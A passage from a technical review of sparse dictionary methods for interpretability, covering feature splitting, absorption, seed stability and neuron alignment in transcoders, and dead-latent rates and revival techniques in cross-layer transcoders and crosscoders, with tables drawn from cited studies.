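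A limited search found no later absorption scores for transcoders trained without a remedy, and none for CLTs or crosscoders trained that way. The calculation predicts that CLTs and crosscoders have the same incentive to absorb, because one latent can carry a combined contribution to every layer it writes to. With the usual crosscoder penalty, which sums a latent's decoder lengths across layers, the argument about vector lengths applies to each layer separately.

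## Transcoders trained at several widths and from several seeds

Testing for feature splitting requires dictionaries of different widths. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of five widths on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, using two random seeds at each width. Most latents did not reappear when only the seed changed. This sensitivity to the seed is a weakness, but it is distinct from splitting, and only some of the paper's results directly concern splitting.

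### Splitting in sparse autoencoders

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues described splitting, which researchers could read as finer detail. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Cunningham and colleagues treated context-specific variants of an apostrophe latent as finer units that each stand for one thing.

Leask and colleagues complicated that reading in 2025 by showing that some latents in their wider SAEs captured information the narrower ones lacked, while others recombined information the narrower ones already had. If latents at one width decompose into latents at another, there is no obvious reason to treat the latents at either width as the model's basic units.

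The training objective can also favour splitting a feature that has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For every sparsity penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a two-valued attribute, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning, and the sets barely overlapped.

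### When two latents count as the same

To say that one latent has split into several, we need a rule for matching latents between dictionaries. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three possible rules. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions that two latents write. Activation similarity measures how far they fire together:

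$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. Suppose a feature has one direction and a varying strength, and one latent fires when the strength is at most 2 while another fires when it is higher. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Causal similarity can differ from both, since two latents with nearly parallel decoders can push the output in opposite directions if the part their directions share has no effect on the rest of the model.

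Suvorikova and colleagues model a split by starting with a parent latent that fires with strength $z$ and writes the direction $d$. They divide the inputs into non-overlapping groups and give each group a child latent, which fires with strength $z$ inside its group, stays at zero outside it, and writes the same $d$. Together the children contribute $zd$ on every input, as the parent did. The activation similarity between a child and the parent is the square root of the share of the parent's squared activation that falls in the child's group. A child with a 64 per cent share scores 0.8, one with a 36 per cent share scores 0.6, and ten children with equal shares score 0.32 each.

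Exactly one child fires wherever the parent fired, so L0 does not change either. The objective therefore has the same value with the parent or with its children, as long as the dictionary has spare latents. If the best direction to write differs slightly between groups, the children can adjust their decoders separately to reduce the error, and training then favours the split. This holds whether the decoder reconstructs the encoder's input or predicts an MLP's output, so it applies to transcoders too. The main limit in practice is that each child's encoder has only one direction and one threshold to pick out its group.

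Whether a split does any harm depends on how easily the resulting latents can be recognised and added back together. This is easy for the separate capital and lowercase "L" latents that Chanin and colleagues found, but someone looking at one of the ten latents in GPT-2 small would not know which others to look for. In both cases the children together still cover everything the parent covered, whereas a general latent no longer covers all of its original cases after absorption.

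### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski had a fixed reference for their transcoders, the neurons of the MLP block itself. Their models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input directions instead of one. If $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ are the two directions for a neuron, its activation on the input $x$ is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \quad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x.$$

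The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. A neuron is therefore strongly active mostly when $g$ is large and positive, but $u$ can have either sign, and so can $a$. For large positive $g$, $a$ is close to $gu$, and the input direction that changes it fastest is $u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$. When $g$ and $u$ have similar magnitude, this direction points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive $u$ and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign, each with its own input direction.

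A *neuron feature* is a transcoder latent whose encoder matches a neuron's input direction and whose decoder matches the same neuron's output direction, both with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so matches this close do not arise by chance.

They looked for neuron features in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the second half of each model's layers, with the threshold at 0.7, neuron features made up 4 to 31 per cent of the dictionary but 14 to 59 per cent of all active latents. These features supplied more than half of the activity in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is higher at the looser threshold, reaching 83 per cent two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B. A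 small part of the dictionary can supply so much of the activity because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents.

Neuron features are not exact copies of their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 strongest in the layer. This may help explain why transcoder latents look cleaner than neurons. A language model could tell neurons apart about as well as transcoder latents when it judged examples from the top of each unit's range, but it did noticeably worse on neurons when the examples came from the whole range.

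### Five widths and two seeds

The width experiment used TopK transcoders with 64 active latents per token, all on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A latent counts as recurring if the dictionary trained from the other seed contains a latent whose encoder and decoder both match it with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table's dictionary shares and counts of recurring latents without a neuron are calculated from the counts that Shabalin and Piotrowski report.

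| Latents in dictionary | Recurring latents | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Neuron features | Recurring, but not neuron features | Neurons matched by a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | 30% | 29.6% | 8.1k | 2.2k | 78% |
| 65k | 13.0k | 20% | 24.9% | 10.2k | 3.4k | 87% |
| 128k | 16.5k | 13% | 21.6% | 11.8k | 5.4k | 90% |
| 256k | 20.4k | 8% | 20.4% | 14.2k | 7.8k | 93% |
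| 1M | 22.0k | 2% | 13.7% | 11.5k | 11.5k | 93% |

Making the dictionary 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubles the number of recurring latents. Of the 64 latents active on each token, about 19 are recurring at the smallest width and about 9 at the largest. At every width, between 89 and 94 per cent of neuron features recur, while the share of other latents that recur falls from 9 per cent at the smallest width to 1 per cent at the largest.

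Shabalin and Piotrowski see little reason to expect wider transcoders to find many new stable features. They note that the widest dictionary has about as many recurring latents (22,000) as the layer has signed neurons (20,480). This comparison is misleading, because only 10,500 of the 22,000 are neuron features. The recurring latents with no matching neuron increase fivefold from the narrowest dictionary to the widest, where they are the majority. Wider transcoders do keep finding stable latents that are not neurons, but very few relative to the width added.

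The last column uses a less strict test, because a latent only has to match the neuron's output direction. Coverage stops rising at 256,000 latents, and beyond that width the number of neuron features falls from 14,200 to 11,500. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that stronger competition makes latents more specialised and less closely aligned with neurons. That would be a form of splitting, but they did not track individual latents across widths to check.

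The results for the widest dictionaries may also be partly due to short training. Each transcoder was trained for 15,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, or about 490 million tokens in total, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion. With 64 active latents per token, the average latent activates about 960,000 times during training in the smallest dictionary, but only about 30,000 times in the largest.

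The sparsity rule seems to matter even more. In a second set of training runs, which used separate code, a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents had 28,000 recurring latents, while a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width had 67,000. Each had only 13,000 or 14,000 neuron features, so at least 53,000 of the JumpReLU transcoder's recurring latents match no neuron. The paper's abstract says that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. If stability means recurring across seeds, that is roughly right for the TopK transcoders but wrong for the JumpReLU one. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the large group of recurring latents that match no neuron but do not explain it.

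### Several latents for one neuron

The most direct evidence on splitting is the number of neuron features per matched neuron. In the 262,000-latent Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the median is two, usually one for each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore describe splitting of neuron features as rare. But the mean is 2.5, and a neuron has only two signs, so at least a fifth of the neuron features must be extra copies for a sign that already has one. These copies could be concentrated on a few neurons.

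They examined two cases, both from layers where the model tracks its position in a line of text. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* to fixed line widths and recorded how active each neuron and latent was at every character position. One neuron in layer 20 had three related latents. Two were ordinary neuron features, one for each sign of the neuron's activation. The third followed the neuron's positive activation across character positions fairly well, but its weights were only weakly aligned with the neuron's (average cosine 0.39).

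The other case, in layer 21, is a better example of splitting. Two latents were about equally aligned with the positive side of one neuron, at 0.70 and 0.68, and their activity curves were shifted relative to the neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski prefer another interpretation. Character position is continuous, and the two latents may cover neighbouring stretches of it, in which case there is no correct number of latents.

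Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of addition contains evidence of splitting, though they do not present it that way. Feucht and colleagues had earlier traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents that write into the same small output subspace as those neurons. They found 48 in a transcoder with 32,768 latents and 87 in one from the same collection with 131,072. Four times the width gave almost twice as many latents for one computation, which is consistent with splitting, but nobody matched the latents of the two dictionaries individually.

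In the wider dictionary, 63 of the 87 latents were closely aligned with the neurons and 24 only loosely. Subtracting the contributions of the 63 cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent. Subtracting those of the 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. Subtracting all 87 together, however, cut accuracy to 30.6 per cent, far more than the two separate effects would suggest. The 24 seem to matter once the others are gone, so calling them artefacts seems too dismissive. Removing only one group at a time would underestimate how much this dictionary contributes to addition.

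Splitting can also be useful, because a sparse dictionary is meant to separate meanings that a neuron mixes together. One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fires on "red" but also on "transparent", "clear" and "visible". In one TopK transcoder, different latents cover different parts of this range, and some respond only to "red". The latents do this partly by combining neurons. A weighted sum of four neurons' output directions matches the decoder of one "red" latent with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the original neuron alone. However, the transcoder had two of these "red" latents, and they fired together. This example comes from a single prompt.

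Shabalin and Piotrowski say that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default. They report no results from first-letter probes, the method Chanin and colleagues used to test for both, so their claim about splitting rests mainly on the number of latents per neuron. That count can miss splits because, in the formal model above, the children share the parent's decoder but need different encoders, and a child is not counted as a neuron feature if its encoder direction is too far from the neuron's.

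### Latents that match no neuron

Some latents may also fail to recur across seeds because training barely determines their directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the random starting weights of two TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents and compared them with the trained weights. The encoders of neuron features ended roughly perpendicular to their starting directions, while those of the other latents still had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. A different seed gives these latents different starting directions, so they would be expected to end up elsewhere. In a JumpReLU transcoder started at the same scale, most live latents moved far from where they started, whether or not they matched a neuron, which fits the higher recurrence of JumpReLU latents.

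They then started a transcoder's encoders at randomly chosen neuron directions, with a little noise added. After training, 92 per cent of the encoders still had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11 per cent after a random start. Yet these two very different sets of encoders predicted the MLP's output almost equally well, with an FVU of 0.209 from the neuron start and 0.195 from the random start at 32 active latents per token. This experiment is better evidence than the seed counts that the dictionary is arbitrary, because it shows directly that the final encoders depend on the starting weights.

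Accurate output is weak evidence that a model has found the original units, even when the model is not a sparse dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary gated MLP to imitate one from layer 17. The two had the same architecture and number of neurons, so a perfect copy was possible. The imitation reached an FVU of 0.023 but reproduced only 72.6 per cent of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold.

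The latents without a matching neuron also capture little of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response. For a transcoder, it is the sum over active latents of $d_i e_i^{\top}$, where $e_i$ is the encoder direction and $d_i$ the decoder direction. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone did equally well, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. Neuron features have an advantage on this measure because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. The other latents could still have approximated that sum jointly, but they did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only JumpReLU transcoders and small changes, so latents that respond correctly to larger interventions could still do badly on this test.

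Transcoders clearly do better than neurons at detecting word pairs such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs and, for each one, chose the single latent or neuron in the first six layers that best detected it. For Gemma 3 4B, the example that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the pair 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with zero for neurons. This doesn't conflict with the seed results from layer 22, because neuron features are scarcer in early layers.

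This advantage also depends heavily on the training method. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with Matryoshka training scored 21.7 per cent on the same measure, compared with 2.6 per cent for a plain TopK transcoder and 0.6 per cent for neurons. On 113 broader classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, code and language, single neurons matched or beat single transcoder latents in every model tested.

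### The same seed test on sparse autoencoders

SAEs have the same instability. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds disagree on most of their latents, and Shabalin and Piotrowski based their seed test on that work. As a matched comparison, they also trained two SAEs on the MLP output of the same Gemma layer, with the same width of 262,144 latents and the same 64 active per token, changing only the seed.

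In the SAEs, 4.8 per cent of latents recurred, compared with 7.8 per cent in the transcoders of that width. As in the transcoders, latents aligned with a neuron recurred far more often than the others (83 per cent against 1.2 per cent in the SAEs), although the SAE analysis used a looser alignment threshold of 0.5. The comparison covers only one layer and one pair of seeds, so the small advantage for transcoders may not mean much. Most latents still did not recur when the objective changed from reconstruction to prediction, and switching from TopK to JumpReLU made a bigger difference.

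Matching latents one to one also exaggerates how much two dictionaries differ. Suvorikova and colleagues allow one latent to correspond to several. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then distribute that weight over the latents of the other dictionary, favouring those that fire on the same inputs. They compared two SAEs, each with only 64 latents, trained on a tiny story-writing model. One SAE had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". Nearly 99 per cent of its weight went to a similar latent in the other SAE, but this made up only 55 per cent of that second latent's weight. The rest came from other latents in the first SAE.

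A strict test could count such a pair as a failure to recur, even though the two latents clearly overlap. The mismatch may arise because the two seeds divide the same material differently, which is closer to splitting than to randomness. On GPT-2 small and two other models, Suvorikova and colleagues also found that weakly active latents account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The latents carrying the last 10 per cent of the activation weight contributed 28 to 40 per cent of the total mismatch, while those carrying the first 50 per cent contributed 16 to 29 per cent. This agrees with the transcoder results, where the latents that fire most often are the most stable.

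Their method needs only activations and decoder directions, so it could also compare a narrow transcoder with a wide one for the same MLP block. If a narrow latent's weight went to a few wide latents that fire on separate parts of its inputs, that would be good evidence of splitting. If the weight were spread over many poor matches, an arbitrary dictionary would be the more likely explanation.

### Why neurons win on KL divergence and lose on FVU

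If many transcoder latents are close to neurons, the neurons alone might be able to replace them. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest few dozen signed neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and put the result back into the model. They measured the damage with FVU and KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement and is zero when they are identical.

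Without correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both FVU and KL divergence. On Gemma 3 4B their FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their FVU was still much higher.

The two measures can disagree because the rest of the model does not use every direction of the MLP's output equally. Suppose the true output is $(2, 5)$ and only the first coordinate affects the prediction. A replacement that returns $(2, 1)$ has a squared error of 16 but leaves the prediction unchanged, while one that returns $(1, 5)$ has a squared error of only 1 but changes the prediction. On this account, the strongest neurons supply most of what later layers use, while transcoders use some of their latents to reconstruct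 variance that hardly affects the model's behaviour. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that adding a skip connection and a further correction for each neuron improved FVU but not KL divergence.

But the comparison is biased towards the neurons, because their correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while Shabalin and Piotrowski report no such training for the transcoders. A transcoder with the same fine-tuning might close the gap, so the result does not show that neurons are the better units.

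The transcoders that started from neuron directions give a fairer comparison, since they had the same training objective as those with a random start. At 32 active latents per token, the neuron start raised FVU slightly but lowered KL divergence from 1.29 to 1.16. The difference is small and has no error bars, but it agrees with the earlier comparison. Attribution graphs are less favourable to neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much of the influence in a graph passes through interpretable units instead of error nodes, the Gemma Scope transcoders beat pruned neurons at the usual sizes of 10 to 100 units per token, but their own TopK transcoders did not.

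## Dead latents in transcoders and crosscoders

Like SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders can contain dead latents, which never fire. Published rates range from 3 to 64 per cent of the dictionary. Both extremes come from dictionaries that use a form of BatchTopK, so the activation rule alone can't explain the range. The rate also depends on the starting weights, how quickly training imposes sparsity, and how dead latents are revived.

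### Why a latent stops learning

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. A latent that outputs zero has no effect on the reconstruction, so its weights get no adjustment. For a ReLU latent, let $h_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$ be the value before the activation function (the pre-activation) and $z_i = \max(0, h_i)$ the activation. If $r$ is the target minus the reconstruction, the gradients of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on one token are

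$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,r,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[h_i > 0]$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 otherwise. Both gradients are zero on any token where the latent is silent. If it is silent on every token, its weights stay where they are. The language model's activations don't change during training either, so the latent remains silent for good. None of this depends on what the dictionary reconstructs.

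Under TopK, a latent also gets no gradient when its pre-activation is positive but too small to rank among the top $k$. Such a latent can become active again without any change to its own weights if the values of other latents fall. Under JumpReLU, the straight-through estimator supplies a gradient only when the pre-activation is close to the threshold.

Some latents are dead from the start. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives how many to expect when the encoder directions are random. The input is the sum of a constant average $\mu$ and a part that varies by token, so each pre-activation is a fixed shift, $e_i \cdot \mu$, plus a varying term. If the average is much larger than the variation, the shift determines the pre-activation almost entirely. Half of all random directions have a negative shift, so under ReLU about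 half of the latents never fire. Under TopK, the same $k$ latents have the largest values on every token, and the rest never fire. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, 99.2 per cent are dead.

That is a limiting case, and subtracting the average from the input removes the shift. But the derivation uses only the encoder's input, so it also applies to transcoders and crosscoders. It gives no reason to think that TopK alone protects against dead latents.

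Other latents die because of the sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the gradient for an active latent is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\,d_i \cdot r.$$

A positive gradient means that training lowers the activation. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. Early in training, when the decoder direction is still nearly random, $d_i \cdot r$ might be only 0.1. The gradient is then $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and the activation falls. If the latent survives until its decoder has learned a useful direction, $d_i \cdot r$ might reach 0.4. The gradient is then $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, so the activation rises despite the same penalty. This is why many researchers impose sparsity gradually. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likewise explains that a gradual start lets latents form before the sparsity objective applies in full.

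### How researchers revive dead latents

Dead latents became a serious problem as SAEs grew. According to *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Templeton and colleagues found that about 22 million latents (64.7 per cent) were dead in an SAE with 34 million.

One remedy is resampling, which gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training. The new encoder direction usually points towards an input that the dictionary reconstructs badly, so the latent fires there and receives gradients again. An SAE can use the same vector as the new decoder direction, but a transcoder needs a different one because its decoder has to write the missing part of the MLP's output.

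Initialising the decoder as the transpose of the encoder has the same limitation as tying their weights. In an SAE, a latent initialised this way writes the direction it reads, so it reduces the error from the first step. Crosscoders can use this method because they reconstruct the activations they read. Transcoders can copy the weights too, but the copied direction is unlikely to be the one the latent needs to write. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) initialises the encoder and decoder weights of its CLTs independently at random.

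The third remedy, an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced for TopK SAEs in 2024, transfers more easily. After the live latents have made their reconstruction, training takes the dead latents with the highest scores on the current token and uses them to reconstruct the error that remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \Big\lVert r - \sum_{i \in S} h_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $S$ is the set of selected dead latents. This loss, multiplied by a small coefficient, joins the main loss. The dead latents don't affect the main reconstruction, but they now have gradients.

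For example, suppose the target is $(3, 4)$ and the live latents produce $(3, 2)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 2)$. If a dead latent with pre-activation 1 and decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the only one selected, the auxiliary loss is $0.6^2 + 1.2^2 = 1.8$. Training turns the decoder towards $(0, 1)$ and raises the pre-activation on inputs like this one. Eventually the pre-activation ranks among the top $k$, and the latent contributes to the ordinary reconstruction.

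Zhuo and colleagues adapt the auxiliary loss to CLTs by selecting dead latents from all layers together. They score each dead latent by multiplying the positive part of its pre-activation by the length of its decoder vectors. This works well for latents that are dead only because other latents outrank them. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token always scores zero, so the auxiliary loss will rarely select it.

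Crosscoder training has used at least two other versions of the auxiliary loss for dead latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* selects 1,744 dead latents by how well their encoder weights align with the remaining error. A transcoder couldn't do this directly, since its encoder reads the MLP's input while the error is in the output. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the dead latents of a small BatchTopK crosscoder are trained to reconstruct the whole activation instead of the error. This also gives them gradients, but it pulls them towards what the live latents already represent, which could produce duplicates.

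### Four cross-layer transcoders on the same model

Zhuo and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of activation rules. They trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model, using 3.2 billion tokens for each. Each CLT has 32,768 latents per layer, or 1,179,648 in total.

The paper proposes Cross-Layer TopK, which pools the latents of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores on each token. Per-Layer TopK keeps exactly 10 per token in every layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK pools over layers and over all the tokens in a batch, and keeps an average of 360 latents per token. The fourth CLT uses JumpReLU with a penalty meant to bring L0 to 360, but its L0 ended at 452.

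A latent counts as dead if it did not fire in the last 250 optimiser steps (about 8.2 million tokens). The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| CLT | Active latents per token | Share dead | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 41.2% | about 486,000 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 3.0% | about 35,000 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 3.0% | about 35,000 |
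| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 3.2% | about 38,000 |

The JumpReLU CLT has about 694,000 live latents, compared with 1.14 million in each of the others. It also reconstructs the MLP outputs least accurately, despite using more latents per token.

Pooling the layers barely changed the dead rate, even though it greatly changed how many latents were active in each layer. Cross-Layer TopK activates 14.4 latents per token in layer 16 but only 0.9 in the last layer. Even there, the average latent should fire about 225 times in 8.2 million tokens, so activating few latents per token need not leave many dead. But latents are unlikely to fire equally often, and Zhuo and colleagues report dead latents only for all layers combined.

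The BatchTopK figure applies to training, before fixed thresholds replace the selection over a batch. Zhuo and colleagues estimate each latent's threshold from batches in which the latent fired, which makes the threshold too high, especially for latents that rarely fire. With these thresholds, average L0 falls from 360 to 289. Some latents that counted as live in training may therefore never fire in use, but the paper doesn't report a dead rate with fixed thresholds.

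### Was the JumpReLU model a fair baseline?

Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Here, the proposed method did no better on dead latents than the two other TopK variants, but the comparison between JumpReLU and TopK in general is doubtful.

JumpReLU did have protection against dead latents. Zhuo and colleagues added an auxiliary loss from Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, with a coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The TopK models used the loss from Gao and colleagues with a coefficient of 1/32. The coefficients are not comparable because the losses measure different things. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, follow the same Anthropic guidance and give this penalty for each latent:

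$$\lambda_1\,\text{ReLU}\big(e^{\tau} - h_i\big)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert,$$

where $e^{\tau}$ is a threshold. The penalty raises any pre-activation that is below the threshold, whatever the dictionary has failed to reconstruct on that token. The TopK loss gives a dead latent more information, because its gradient depends on the missing part of the target. So the comparison changes the revival method along with the activation rule, and Zhuo and colleagues did not train a TopK model without its auxiliary loss to separate the two.

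The sparsity schedules also differ, although both take about a quarter of training. The TopK models start with 3,600 active latents per token and steadily reduce this to 360. For JumpReLU, the weight of the sparsity penalty rises from 0 to 5, but the schedule doesn't set how fast L0 falls. With the published starting weights, pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 0.58, while the JumpReLU threshold starts at about 0.03. Nearly half of the latents, about 565,000, should therefore be active on each token at the start. Training has to cut that number by a factor of more than 1,000, compared with a factor of 10 for TopK.

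The form of the penalty makes an abrupt fall more likely. It is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\text{target}}}\,\big(L_0 - L_0^{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

so the pressure on L0 is proportional to its distance from the target. At a given $\lambda$, the pressure at 565,000 active latents is about 6,000 times what it is at 452. Zhuo and colleagues say that many latents die if sparsity decreases too fast, and that they had to tune $\lambda$ to avoid this. They also say that the pressure becomes too weak near the target, which is why L0 stalled at 452.

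The paper reports results for only one JumpReLU configuration, with the same learning rate as the TopK models. A slower increase in $\lambda$, a higher starting threshold or a stronger auxiliary loss might have left fewer latents dead. The result is good evidence that JumpReLU is harder to train in this setting, but it doesn't establish 41.2 per cent as the normal rate of dead latents in JumpReLU CLTs.

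### Other transcoders

The training curves in *CLT-Forge* support the schedule-based explanation. Draye and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT for GPT-2 on 209 million tokens, with 24,576 latents per layer. As the weight of the sparsity penalty increased, L0 fell by a factor of about 1,000 and the number of dead latents grew. Explained variance peaked early and then declined.

Their sparsity penalty levels off for large activations, as is usual for CLTs, so it mainly pushes down latents that fire weakly, which are also the closest to dying. The curves come from a single run in which the penalty weight and the training time increased together, so they can't show how much each contributed. A run with a constant penalty weight would help separate the two effects.

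In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on Anthropic's own models with the same kind of sparsity penalty, also using JumpReLU. These CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such totals can greatly overstate the number of live latents. At the dead rate of the JumpReLU model on Qwen, fewer than 18 million of 30 million latents would be live.

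Researchers use revival in single-layer transcoders as well as CLTs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 latents and 128 active per token. If a latent had been silent for 10 million tokens, an auxiliary loss with a coefficient of 1/32 forced it to activate. We can infer little from its use here about how well revival worked.

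### Dead rates in crosscoders

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) published dead rates for 32 crosscoders in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They count a latent as dead if it has not fired on any of the last 10 million training tokens, the same window that Bricken and colleagues used for SAEs. Zhuo and colleagues used a slightly shorter window of 8.2 million tokens, which gives slightly higher rates. For example, a latent that fires at random, on average once in 5 million tokens, has a 19 per cent chance of staying silent for 8.2 million tokens and a 14 per cent chance for 10 million. This difference is far too small to explain the gaps between the published rates.

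Longer windows can make a bigger difference. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a window of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. The same latent would almost certainly fire within 50 million tokens. The paper also measures a recovery rate, the share of latents dead in one window that fire in the next. When the dead rate is stable, this would show whether the same latents stay dead or some revive while others die.

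Each crosscoder compares a base model with a version fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice or stating a false claim as fact. Kassem and colleagues tested BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active latents. They compared these with a variant that reserves some latents for features the two models share, and with their own Delta-Crosscoder, which also trains some latents to predict the difference between the models. The table gives the percentage of dead latents.

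| Fine-tuned model | Latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active | Reserved shared latents | Delta-Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports | 20,480 | 16.1 | 33.5 | 17.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama, risky finance | 20,480 | 14.2 | 30.8 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama, bad medical advice | 20,480 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 17.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen, extreme sports | 17,920 | 13.0 | 64.3 | 23.2 | 22.4 |
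| Qwen, hidden preference | 17,920 | 8.3 | 57.8 | 9.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemma, secret word | 17,920 | 20.4 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama, false facts on baking | 10,240 | 57.1 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| Llama, false facts on abortion | 10,240 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 56.0 |

Kassem and colleagues say that Delta-Crosscoder's dead rate is similar to or lower than that of the fixed-sparsity baselines in most settings. It had a lower rate than BatchTopK with 200 active latents in six of eight cases, but its average over all eight was higher, at 30 per cent compared with 25. The Qwen model with a hidden preference raised the average, because Delta-Crosscoder left 64.2 per cent of latents dead there and BatchTopK left 8.3 per cent.

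More than half of the latents in the two smallest dictionaries are dead under every method, whereas in SAEs dead latents are a particular problem in large dictionaries. Allowing 400 active latents instead of 200 increased the dead rate in five of the eight cases, sometimes by a factor of four or more, even though it should give more latents a chance to fire. The extra active latents may leave less error for the auxiliary loss to use, though the paper doesn't test this and explained variance often rose only slightly.

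The way Delta-Crosscoder divides its dictionary could explain some of its dead latents. It reserves 20 per cent of its latents for features shared by two nearly identical models and 80 per cent for differences between them. In preliminary runs, Kassem and colleagues found that a smaller shared part left more latents dead, particularly among the non-shared ones. In the Qwen case with 64.2 per cent of latents dead, at least 7,929 of the 14,336 non-shared latents must be dead, even if every shared latent is too. Narrow fine-tuning may not create enough differences to occupy so many latents.

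### Architecture, activation rule or schedule

The crosscoder results show that BatchTopK does not guarantee a low rate of dead latents. Kassem and colleagues' rates are between 2 and 21 times the CLT's 3.0 per cent, although their training settings list an auxiliary loss with the same coefficient that Zhuo and colleagues used, 1/32. They trained on about 200 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as were used for the CLT, so dead latents had less time to revive. The models, data and objective also differed, so shorter training is only one possible explanation for the higher rates.

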